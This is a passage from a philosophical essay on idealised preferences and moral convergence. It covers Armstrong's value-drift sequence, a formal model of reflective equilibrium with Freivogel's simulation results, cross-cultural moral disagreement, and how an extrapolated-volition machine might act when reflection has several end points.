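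If we don't consult her attitudes, the most promising procedure is to give her full information. Carlsmith sees the attraction, because someone who knew everything would have nothing left to learn from the world before making up her mind. But a widower might not want to know whether his wife was faithful, even if someone offered to tell him. Informing him anyway would give truth more weight than he does. It is also unclear why the result should have authority over him. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it had full information. We could perhaps turn an ant into a vast intelligence and ask it, but the answer would hardly tell us what is good for the ant.

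Full information also leaves conflicts between values unresolved, so theorists add the requirement that the idealised person be calm, empathetic or vividly imaginative. These requirements contain value judgements. No fact shows that people judge better when calm than when emotional. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Another suggestion is to borrow whatever standards of reasoning work in physics and mathematics. But if preferring simple theories helps physicists, it helps because the truths of physics are often simple, and subjectivists think ethics has no such truths to find.

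Using a person's own attitudes to decide what counts as a bias avoids imposing a standard on her. If she trusts her judgement most when she is calm, then her idealised deliberation should be calm. But she may also think that anyone who can stay calm about cruelty has failed to understand it. Telling her to resolve this conflict by ideal reflection does not help, because she would first have to decide whether ideal reflection is calm.

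It is also unclear why her opinions about her desires should outrank the desires themselves. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. If the procedure based Huck's ideal self on his wishes about what kind of boy to be, it might remove his sympathy for Jim. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide when a preference about preferences is strong enough to override an ordinary one.

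A person can also make mistakes about procedures. She might endorse one that keeps all her beliefs as they were when she was twenty. We want to say she wouldn't choose it if she knew more, but that already appeals to her idealised attitudes. The appeal is circular as it stands, because we need a procedure for idealising her before we can find out which procedure her ideal self would choose.

### Self-approval and the checking of checks

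One way out of the circle is to accept any procedure if the person it produces would agree that she should have gone through it, but nearly any procedure passes this test. Carlsmith gives the example of someone brainwashed into becoming a paperclip maximiser, who would be glad of the brainwashing because it taught him to care about paperclips.

Suppose people would approve of every good procedure after going through it, and of 95% of bad ones. Learning that they approve of a procedure should then raise the odds that it is good by only about 5%. Their disapproval would be much stronger evidence that it is bad. For example, if a drug leaves people wishing they had never taken it, that is a strong reason to keep it out of the procedure.

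We could instead have something else check the procedure. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies, after thinking for just as long, wouldn't reject any step in their reasoning. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more copies to check the checkers. Wherever he stops, there could be a mistake that one more level of checking would have caught.

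An accountant has the same worry, but she can estimate how many errors remain. If each independent check catches 90% of the remaining errors, three checks leave one in a thousand of the original errors, and she can decide that this is good enough. The subjectivist can't estimate an error rate, because for her a mistake is whatever the complete process would reject, and she hasn't yet said what that process is. She could reasonably stop if further checks no longer changed the answer, but then she is assuming that the checking has a limit.

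### Learning or corruption?

Carlsmith's egoist novel contains no errors for a procedure to remove. Before reading it, an altruist would call its effect corruption, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. Somebody could presumably write an equally truthful novel that turned egoists into altruists, and its readers would be just as grateful.

One possible test for bias is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message. If a hypnotic pattern of pixels could convince people of anything, we have reason to discount what it convinces them of. But the novel works because of what it says, so it passes this test, and some attachments we value, such as love of one's home town, fail it.

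Another test is whether the person understands how she changed. Franklin and colleagues report the view that subliminal influence is wrong because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. They also mention Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative when it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A reader of the novel can know exactly how it affects people, read it slowly and argue with every chapter, so the novel seems to pass this test too.

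Sobel's justification for idealising suggests asking whether the altruist's old desires depended on a false picture. If she had imagined that everyone she helped was grateful, and the novel showed her that they weren't, she learned something. But if she already knew what helping people is like, the novel changed what she cared about without correcting any mistake.

The same problem arises with pleasure. Carlsmith imagines that people who use a machine that produces bliss come to regard such experiences as the highest good, because their brains receive a strong reward. Good food, travel and love affect the brain similarly, so he doesn't think we can dismiss the machine merely because of how it works. A person who has never used it may be missing something, or may have avoided an addiction.

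A moral realist can say that whether the novel biases the altruist depends on whether egoism is true, though she may not know if it is. For a subjectivist, it depends on whether reading the novel belongs in the idealisation procedure. She could let the altruist exclude the novel because he now objects to becoming an egoist, but then a racist could equally exclude every book that would make him less racist.

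### Seven Armstrongs

The novel changes a person all at once. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a more gradual change that might happen if someone extrapolated his volition.

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders why he should favour humans, and decides to value all sentient creatures equally.
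4. Armstrong 4 finds the idea of sentience unclear and arbitrary, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that the boundary of life is unclear too, since viruses are hard to classify. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything can be beautiful to the right beholder, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

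Each version of the person chooses the next change, but the first version would be appalled by the last. This is possible because someone can approve of every step without approving of the total change. Suppose values could be placed on a line, and someone would accept any change of one unit but reject any change of three or more. After six one-unit changes in the same direction, each welcome at the time, he would hold values he would have rejected at the start.

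Armstrong does not think the last self's values deserve any weight just because they developed out of his own. He says torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have developed out of his own too. Now that he knows where the path leads, he wants to change it, and he wants his initial values to prevail whenever the two sets of values conflict greatly.

Readers found ordinary mistakes in the sequence. An unclear boundary between living and non-living things doesn't make everything equally alive. Resolving to value "all worthwhile things" commits a person to nothing. And someone can value everything without valuing it all equally, just as a shopper who values both her money and the cereal can still choose between them. Armstrong replied that the example was only an illustration, and he invited one critic to substitute his own example of drift. The criticism still matters,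 because a procedure that removed slips in logic would probably stop this sequence at the fourth step but would not stop the novel.

In a comment, Yudkowsky imagined showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what extrapolation should not do. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's continuation, the man says he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks him for a rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

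One proposed safeguard is to simulate an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7, and to accept the later values only if Armstrong 1 is eventually convinced. This would rule out an outcome that nobody could justify to him. Another reader asked whether hypnosis or clever manipulation would count as convincing him, and the proposer then excluded any method that the other party would consider unfair if he knew all the facts. But the two selves might have different rules of argument, and someone would still have to decide which facts were relevant enough to mention.

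The length of the argument is also a problem. If it can go on indefinitely, Armstrong 7 can lead Armstrong 1 through the same six changes, one at a time, and the safeguard adds nothing. If it has to be short, Armstrong 1 will reject anything that takes years of education to appreciate, and Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer would never accept good advice about artificial intelligence. The order of Armstrong 7's points might matter too.

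The safeguard might also protect values that ought to change. A devoted racist may remain unconvinced however fair the argument, and the proposer accepted that such a person's extrapolated values might then stay racist. One reader compared Armstrong 1 to an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. Both are appalled by where the argument leads. We think the man is wrong and Armstrong is right, but a subjectivist can't use that judgement as the test.

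Another suggestion was to allow only two or three changes between a person and his extrapolated self, and let that self decide whether to allow more. This limits the drift only if each change is small, and nobody explained why the number should be two or three. The limit might be a sensible precaution for someone building a machine, but it looks arbitrary as an account of what is good for a person.

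### Errors that anyone can recognise

Some faults don't raise this difficulty. A false belief about deterrence or an invalid inference is an error whatever anyone values. Circular preferences are nearly as clear. Carlsmith describes a woman who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays a dollar for each exchange of tickets, she can end up with her original ticket and three dollars less. She can recognise the fault by her own standards, since she wants both the holiday and the money.

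These errors probably explain only part of the divergence. Guess and Coppock's capital punishment experiment allows a rough estimate of how much factual beliefs contribute. Supporters and opponents were about four points apart in their support. Among opponents, evidence that raised belief in deterrence by one point raised support by much less than a point. At that rate, moving someone from one end of the deterrence scale to the other would close only about a third of the gap. At the supporters' rate, it would close the whole gap, but few people's beliefs about deterrence are that far apart. Other facts also matter, such as how often courts convict the innocent, so this estimate may understate the potential effect of information.

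False beliefs explain even less of the order effects in trolley cases, because the experimenters told all participants which people would die. Logical inconsistency doesn't explain these effects either, since a person can give a consistent pair of verdicts whichever order the cases come in.

Removing a recognised error can also leave several possible results. The woman with circular preferences can break the circle by reversing any one of the three. Consistency doesn't determine which one she should reverse, and her favourite city will be New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles depending on which she picks.

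Other dispositions are much harder to classify. Some utilitarians would call a parent biased for saving her own child instead of two strangers, though almost everyone else would admire her. Some people treat disgust as a relic of our fear of disease, while others think it is a sign of real degradation. Philosophers also disagree about how much weight to give an intuition that conflicts with a well-supported theory. These disagreements could explain much of the divergence in people's moral views, including disputes about how much we owe to distant strangers and whether it is permissible to push one man to his death to save five.

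If a procedure removed partiality, disgust and trust in intuition from everyone, many people might well come to agree on something like utilitarianism. But the procedure would have produced that agreement, just as the averaging rule produced 0.6. In the comments on his post, Armstrong suggested that when a process leads to few end points, it determines the outcome more than people's initial values do. He thought that a process that took ten trillion moral starting points to a thousand end points would clearly be flawed. A reader objected that a problem can easily have fewer satisfactory solutions than places to start. That is true of problems with an independent standard for a solution. Before relying on this objection, a subjectivist would have to explain what made those thousand end points satisfactory, apart from the process having led to them.

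## Reflective equilibrium and agreement between people

A subjectivist needs a standard for a satisfactory end point that doesn't refer to an independent moral truth. The best-known candidate is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person reaches it when she has adjusted her particular judgements and her general principles until they fit together. She can use this standard without already knowing the right answers. But people with very different outlooks might all meet it, so it may not bring them to agreement.

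### Judgements and principles

Suppose a woman adopts the principle that nobody should ever lie. Then she imagines a murderer asking her where his victim is hiding. She is sure she should lie to him, so she changes her principle to allow lies to people who have no right to the truth. The new principle also lets her lie to a nosy colleague, which she had thought was wrong. She trusts the principle more than that judgement, so she gives up the judgement. She has reached equilibrium when she no longer wants to change any of her principles or judgements.

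Rawls wanted people to start from what he called considered judgements, which exclude any they make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Others would allow every judgement as a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes one such view, on which our intuitions are "simply opinions", and so are our philosophical theories. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends starting from judgements at all, on the grounds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts.

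In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit the judgements she already has, apart from a few that she corrects. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the philosophical arguments for them, and background theories on subjects such as human nature and the purpose of morality. This could change her outlook completely. Norman Daniels, who developed the idea in 1979, hoped that it would make moral disagreements easier to resolve, since people could argue about the background theories too.

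Wide equilibrium is close to what defenders of ideal reflection have in mind. Rawls asked whether there would be only one such equilibrium, but declined to speculate. A 2013 forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, objects to speaking of a single equilibrium because, as Marcello also argued, one person might have several end points or none.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that the method is too weak to justify anyone's views. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the claim that we are morally required to kill people at random now and then. He is calm and confident about this and has nothing to gain from it, so the judgement passes Rawls's tests. If he follows the method faultlessly, he may reach a coherent outlook that still includes this claim, but Kelly and McGrath think he would be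 unreasonable to believe it. We could insist that people start only from reasonable judgements, but then they would have to do the most important work, identifying those judgements, before using the method.

*Reflective equilibrium is enough* replies that the method can secure reasonable commitments without a strong filter of this kind, and rejects even Rawls's weaker one. This might well work for a man who is otherwise like us. He presumably also thinks that it would be wrong for someone to kill his sister at random, and that people need a good reason to harm others. His judgement about killing conflicts with these beliefs, so the easiest way to make his views coherent is to give it up. The reply is less convincing if the rest of his judgements are just as strange. A realist can then say that his view is coherent but false, while a subjectivist who relies on coherence has to accept his equilibrium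 or find something else wrong with it.

### Scoring an equilibrium

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute have relied on metaphors such as "fit" and "balance". Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced them with a model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of claims about a topic and the logical relations between them. The person's *commitments* are the claims she currently accepts. They can't include both a claim and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways. Her *theory* is a consistent set of claims that serve as principles. The model scores the combination from 0 to 1 in three respects:

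- *Account* is how well the implications of the theory match her commitments. The score falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply one, and falls by less if it implies something she has not yet accepted.
- *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply many claims.
- *Faithfulness* is how far she has kept the commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

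Each score is 1 − x², where x measures how far she falls short. For account and faithfulness, x is the total penalty divided by the number of claims on the list, counting a claim and its negation as one. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of claims that the theory implies. The overall score is a weighted average of the three, with weights in the main examples of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

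The person first picks the theory that scores best with her present commitments, and then the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. She always stops eventually, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. She is in *full* equilibrium if no other combination would score higher and her theory implies exactly the claims she accepts.

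Beisbart and colleagues use letters in place of moral claims, but one of their examples fits the following case. A woman accepts these five verdicts:

1. It is wrong to kill an innocent person whom somebody else is about to kill anyway.
2. It is wrong to push a man in front of a boxcar to save five people.
3. It is wrong to kill a stranger for his money.
4. It is right to divert the boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five.
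5. It is right to give money to charities that save lives.

She can choose between two general principles. "Never kill an innocent person" implies the first three verdicts, contradicts the fourth and leaves the fifth open. "Always save as many lives as possible" implies the last three, contradicts the second and leaves the first open.

She could keep all five verdicts and treat each as a separate principle. She would score 1 for account and faithfulness but 0.67 for systematicity, giving an overall score of 0.82. If she instead adopts either general principle and brings her verdicts into line with it, she scores 1 for account and systematicity and 0.92 for faithfulness, giving an overall score of 0.99. To follow the principle against killing, she has to reject verdict 4 and drop verdict 5. To follow the principle about saving lives, she has to reject verdict 2 and drop verdict 1. These two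 options have exactly the same score, so the choice between them is random in the model.

So the same person can start from the same judgements, make no mistakes, and reach full equilibrium with either of two opposed moral theories. The result also depends on the weights. If faithfulness counted more than four times as much as systematicity, she would do better to keep all five verdicts than to adopt either principle. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself fixes these weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. If people may choose, differences in how much they value systematicity could lead them to many different end points.

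The model also helps assess Kelly and McGrath's objection. Suppose someone starts with only the first three verdicts and one absurd judgement that has no logical connection with them. He scores 0.998 if he adopts the principle against killing and drops the absurd judgement, and 0.989 if he keeps that judgement as a second principle. So he drops it, as defenders of the method would hope. But he drops it because it is isolated, and he would drop an equally isolated sensible judgement just as readily. An absurd judgement that implied many of his other views would probably survive.

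### How often different starting points lead to the same end

In a study published in 2023, Andreas Freivogel ran this model on 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven claims. He gave each set two random starting points, as if two people were thinking about the same topic, and spread these pairs fairly evenly from similar to very different. He gave account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10, because these weights often led to full equilibrium. About half of the 26,000 starting points reached it, and his main results concern only those.

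| Comparison | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points with exactly one full equilibrium, among those with at least one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs that reached the same equilibrium, among those with exactly one each | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |
| Pairs of views that were compatible at the start | 517 of 7,368 | 7% |
| Pairs of views that were compatible at the end | 2,260 of 7,368 | 31% |

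Two sets of views are compatible here if someone could accept everything in both without contradiction. A single person's reflection usually had one end point (first row), but two people usually reached different ones (second row), though on average their views were slightly more similar at the end than at the start.

The rise in compatibility overstates how much people came to agree with each other, because part of it must come from individuals becoming consistent with themselves. A person whose starting views contradict each other automatically counts as incompatible with everyone else, and random starting views often do contradict each other. Reaching equilibrium removes this internal conflict. However, 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible, because each person had adopted a simple theory that contradicted the other's.

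In a second set of runs, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different end points. This counts against the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify any set of views. But on every topic, each of the seven claims appeared in at least one end point and its negation appeared in another, so somebody who reasoned well could still reject any one of the claims.

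Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium supports pluralism, with several justified outlooks but not an unlimited number. He thinks the preference for systematic theories explains most of the agreement, since it leaves people with fewer theories to choose from. Agreement increased when he gave systematicity more weight. A subjectivist can't defend this preference as a guide to moral truth, so she would need another reason why people who care little about systematicity should revise their judgements to make them more systematic.

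People in the model never talk to each other or learn that anyone disagrees. They hold all their commitments equally firmly, and they know every relevant claim and logical connection from the start, so they never meet a new argument. They also compare all the possible theories at once. The order in which they consider things can therefore affect them only through the random choices that break ties. Since real people revise their views piece by piece, the figure of 77% may well be too high for them. But people who know each other's conclusions might revise their own further and move closer to agreement.

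Other models might also give different rates. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but they still found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the 2021 model with three variants and concludes that the choice between them should depend on the context. Agreement between people is hard to achieve in both the 2021 model and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, even though neither depends on anybody reasoning badly, and this matters more than the exact percentages.

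### Would fully rational people want the same things?

These models describe which claims people would accept, while an idealising subjectivist wants to know what they would desire. Michael Smith connected the two in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person has a reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Like Williams, he thought a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. He added that correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, much as Rawls described people doing with their judgements.

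Williams thought that people who start with different motivations may have different reasons even after ideal deliberation. Smith disagreed, claiming that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there would be no such things as reasons. He counted a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, so someone who likes wine and someone who likes beer can agree that wine drinkers should go to the wine bar and beer drinkers to the pub.

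Smith argues that it would be arbitrary for a person's reasons to depend on the desires she happens to start with, and that an arbitrary fact can't justify anything. But people often keep a desire after learning that it depended on an accident, as with love for a husband or a home town. Smith also argues that moral argument has a good record. For example, people once disagreed deeply about slavery, and now they largely agree. Where disagreement persists, he thinks it is often because one side relies on authority instead of reasoning about the question.

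Sobel's *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) challenged the claim. It is hard to find anything in Smith's description of full rationality that would force people to agree. Two people can know all the same facts and each have coherent desires, while one cares most about equality and the other about achievement. Smith's treatment of taste also causes trouble. If a liking for wine is part of someone's circumstances, a liking for cruelty might be too. Everyone could then agree that cruel people should be cruel, which is not the kind of agreement Smith wanted. He needs a rule for deciding which desires count as circumstances, and information and coherence don't provide one.

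Sharon Street sharpened this difficulty in 2009 with examples of people she called ideally coherent eccentrics. One is a Caligula, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what suffering is like, his other desires fit with this one, and he has made no logical mistake. Another is Derek Parfit's man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone else, but on Monday he chooses agony the next day over a mild ache on Wednesday.

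If such people are possible, full rationality doesn't guarantee convergence. Street accepts that the eccentrics would have reason to do what their values recommend. She thinks this sounds outrageous mainly because we find it hard to imagine them properly. We tend to picture Caligula as a human being with some buried sympathy or a wish for friends, which would give him reasons to stop. Someone who had neither would be more alien than any actual tyrant.

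Smith could answer that Caligula's desires are not coherent, or that a fully rational person would see the value of other people's lives. The first seems false of the man Street describes. The second treats value as something rational people perceive, so Smith would have to give up the idea that their desires make things valuable. The eccentrics are therefore a serious problem for Smith's claim about every possible rational agent. They matter less to a subjectivist who only hopes that human beings would converge, since she can say that hardly any human beings are like them.

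### Disagreement among actual people

The relevant evidence for this weaker hope is how and why actual people disagree. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias examined it in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), which argues against moral realists who expect disagreement to disappear among informed and rational people. They looked for disagreements that would survive under ideal conditions, which they called fundamental. A disagreement qualifies only if it cannot be explained by factual ignorance, self-interest, faulty reasoning or different background beliefs.

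Doris and Plakias take one of their cases from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's work on the "culture of honour" in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the country letters from an invented job applicant, who in one version had stolen cars and in the other had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée. Employers in the South and West answered the killer more sympathetically than employers in the North did, but the regions treated the thief alike. Doris and Plakias doubt that southerners are more sympathetic to such a killing because they are misinformed or irrational.

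A defender of convergence can dispute this. Nisbett and Cohen themselves trace the culture of honour to herding communities with little law enforcement, where a man who let an insult pass invited others to steal his animals. Some southerners may still believe that failing to respond to an insult is dangerous, in which case they disagree with northerners partly about a fact. Or they may have kept an attitude that made sense for their ancestors and would drop it if they reflected on its origin. But they might also still value honour for its own sake after reflecting.

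Doris and Plakias also discuss a case in which a magistrate frames an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Chinese participants were less likely than Americans to say the authorities had acted wrongly, and more likely to blame the potential rioters. A third case comes from Richard Brandt, who lived among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children kept birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died, and adults mostly saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a difference in factual belief, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, and couldn't find one. Michele Moody-Adams later objected that an outsider would find it very hard to establish that two peoples understand an act in the same way.

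Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) raised doubts about the evidence from the South but thought a study of a rural Mayan community offered a better example. Members of the community, unlike most Westerners, did not seem to treat harmful actions as morally worse than harmful omissions. This is closer to a difference in basic moral outlook, because the two groups disagree about whether the distinction between actions and omissions matters morally. But it doesn't show what either group would think after hearing the arguments on both sides.

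These cases can't settle whether people would converge, because nobody in them had reflected under anything like ideal conditions. Someone who believes in convergence can always blame a disagreement on another hidden error, and a sceptic can reply that it would persist after the error was corrected. We can reasonably expect some of these disagreements to shrink, because people do hold false beliefs about the effects of violence and about other peoples, but it would be surprising if all of them rested on factual mistakes.

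Philosophers have spent much longer on moral arguments than the employers had. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about 1,800 philosophers which views they accepted or leaned towards. Among the main theories of ethics, about 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 31% consequentialism. They agreed more about some cases. About 63% would divert the trolley and 13% would not, while 56% would refuse to push the man and 22% would push him. Roughly half thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. These figures cover philosophers of all kinds, but specialists in ethics are also divided over the same theories.

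The survey shows that decades of argument among intelligent people have not produced agreement, but it is weak evidence about the limit of deliberation. A single survey can't show whether philosophers' views are converging or diverging, and it doesn't follow the same people as they learn more. We also can't treat their answers as independent, since philosophers read many of the same papers, learn from each other, and perhaps enter the profession because they already have certain views. Shared training might explain why they agree about the trolley problem, and they might still disagree about theories because journals reward originality. The order in which philosophers read the trolley cases can also change their verdicts.

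The labels may also exaggerate the disagreement. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantian, consequentialist and contractualist ethics agree, so that their supporters are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He also expected people to reach similar normative beliefs in ideal conditions, including freedom from distorting influences. That hope is natural for a realist like Parfit, but a subjectivist would need to say what counts as distortion before she could share it.

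### After a very long time

People might not agree even if they had vastly more time and ability to reflect. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how good the distant future is likely to be, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it is unlikely that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They think this is so whether or not moral realism is true, even under fairly good conditions that include help from AI systems that reason about ethics better than any human can.

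If moral realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, because there is a truth for them to converge on. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that truth to strike most people as strange and to demand things they don't want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether a sincere moral belief always motivates the person who holds it. If it does, people may avoid learning a truth that would make them act against their own interests. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it, just as some people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

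If realism is false, morality stays closer to what people want, but they may want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism and ask what would make different people's idealised preferences agree. A single correct way of idealising would help, but subjectivists have trouble justifying one. If people each reflect in their own way, they will differ about how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their present views.

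Their ethical views also leave many details open. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which of countless possible experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Without an independent fact about which experiences are best, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they chose the same ones.

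This argument is strong under the essay's strict standard for agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so if two sides differ even slightly about the best kind of experience, one could lose nearly everything it cares about. A theory of what is good for someone, or of which acts are wrong, doesn't usually need such precision. The two utilitarians would still agree that torture is bad and that curing malaria is good. So the argument counts heavily against a unique limit but much less against a large area of agreement.

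They also deny that present agreement is good evidence of future agreement, which bears on Smith's appeal to the record of moral argument. People with different ultimate values all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost anything. Pressure, rather than argument, can also produce real agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

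Their other reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may not be. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. A footnote in Forethought's essay gives a more exact model, in which each person's views drift at random, independently of everyone else's. The expected distance between any two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so people who reflect for 100 times as long end up, on average, 10 times as far apart.

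This model assumes that nothing pulls people's views in any direction, which is the point in dispute. If arguments also drew everyone slightly towards a common view, and drew people harder the further they were from it, the distance between them would grow for a while and then level off. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that something would have to provide this pull. They suggest it might be the strength of the arguments for the correct view, or something in the nature of good experiences that leads those who have them to see that they are good. Such a pull would probably also work on aliens and AI systems, so MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible that humans would converge only with each other.

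Some commenters on the essay gave a different reason to expect agreement. They predicted that after reflection they would want other people, especially those now similar to them, to get what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that such a long process will make a person extraordinarily different from who they were at the start. They compare the commenters to a six-year-old who is sure that he and a classmate will be best friends for ever. The comparison seems fair for affection between particular people, but a general wish for others to get what they want might last longer. Even then, people who shared this wish would have to decide what to do when others' wants conflict.

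Yudkowsky and others fear that a powerful AI with values slightly different from ours would create a world that we would find worthless. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning might apply between humans. If two people whose values look almost the same in daily life each turned those values into a system and followed it to its conclusion, their small differences could become very large.

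The example of the five verdicts shows how this can happen. Suppose one woman accepts all of them except the fourth, because she thinks it wrong to divert the boxcar. Another accepts all except the second, because she thinks it right to push the man. They agree about three verdicts and disagree about two. In the model, the first woman adopts the principle against killing and the second the principle about saving lives. They now disagree about both principles as well as the two boxcar cases, and agree only that it is wrong to kill a stranger for his money.

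Freivogel's simulations suggest that this is not the typical result, since people's views became slightly more similar on average. But the simulated people only considered the same seven claims, and Carlsmith mainly worries about what happens when people extend their principles to situations they have never faced. The two women could agree about nearly everything in ordinary life, where they seldom have to choose between killing one person and letting five die. They would need their principles much more often if they had to design a society from scratch or decide what kinds of beings should exist in a million years.

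## What to do with an indeterminate limit

Two people whose reflections end in different places can each follow their own conclusion. But if one person's reflection could end in several places, none better qualified than the others, she has no single conclusion to follow, and she still has to act, as does anyone who acts for her.

### Keeping what every end point endorses

The most cautious response is to count a question as settled only if every admissible (that is, well enough qualified) end point leads to the same answer. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to eat no meat, only meat from animals that lived well, or factory-farmed meat, and her reflection could end in any of three outlooks.

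| End point | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Killing animals for food is wrong | No meat | Well-kept meat | Factory-farmed meat |
| 2. Animals gain from a good life, even a short one | Well-kept meat | No meat | Factory-farmed meat |
| 3. Suffering matters, but shared meals matter more | Well-kept meat | Factory-farmed meat | No meat |

The three agree only that eating meat from well-kept animals is better than eating factory-farmed meat. They disagree about how eating no meat compares with either. So she gets a partial ranking, which rules out factory-farmed meat when she could have the other kind, and leaves her free to choose between meat from well-kept animals and no meat.

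Adding an end point can remove comparisons from this ranking but can never add one. Suppose a fourth outlook gives animals no weight and ranks the options only by cost, with factory-farmed meat first, no meat second and well-kept meat last. Now no comparison holds at every end point, and this would be true even if a thousand others ranked well-kept meat above factory-farmed meat. The ranking therefore depends on whether the fourth outlook is admissible, and a subjectivist can't exclude it for being callous if it is fully informed and coherent. She could keep the comparisons that hold at most end points, but then she has to decide how to count end points, which is the same difficulty that arose for averaging over every order of arguments.

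Carlsmith is more relaxed about this. He points out that some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly who qualifies. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as they could, so he can call it a mistake for him to spend his life on either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a related reason for optimism. People value many things as means to other things they value, so someone who knows some of a person's values can infer others, including her attitude to a large catastrophe. This is convincing for catastrophes, since most human aims fail if everyone is dead. But people can agree about means while their ends differ, as all four outlooks on meat could favour human survival.

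Yudkowsky applies the cautious response to a machine, which he proposes should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Where reflection could lead to several stable outlooks, he says the machine should not decide for itself but should "hold satisficing avenues open", which means keeping good enough futures possible.

This is sensible when waiting does little harm, but doing nothing also has consequences. Suppose the woman eats factory-farmed meat when the machine starts to act for her. With three end points, it would switch her to meat from well-kept animals. With four, it would leave her alone, and she would go on eating the option ranked worst at two of the four end points. Waiting can also remove an option. If she is unsure whether to have a child and waits long enough, she will no longer be able to have one.

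In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic of extrapolated volition expected that such a machine would have very little left to act on. A defender told him to hand over all the money in his bank account if he really had no coherent preferences. The critic replied that he obviously had preferences now, and that any extrapolation of him would have some too, but that different extrapolations might share almost none. The defender thought coherence was a matter of degree, and expected reflection to increase it without ever making it complete. Both could be right, since each extrapolated self could be more coherent than the critic is today and still disagree with the others.

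### Drawing an end point at random

If requiring unanimity settles too little, we could accept any end point from a well-chosen set. The LessWrong commenter who was willing to draw one at random gave the example of a computer emulating 1,000 copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, living together comfortably and for ever. They would discuss what an AI should do with the physical universe until a large supermajority backed a plan. The commenter accepted that slightly different versions of this procedure could lead to very different plans, but would still consider the outcome pretty good.

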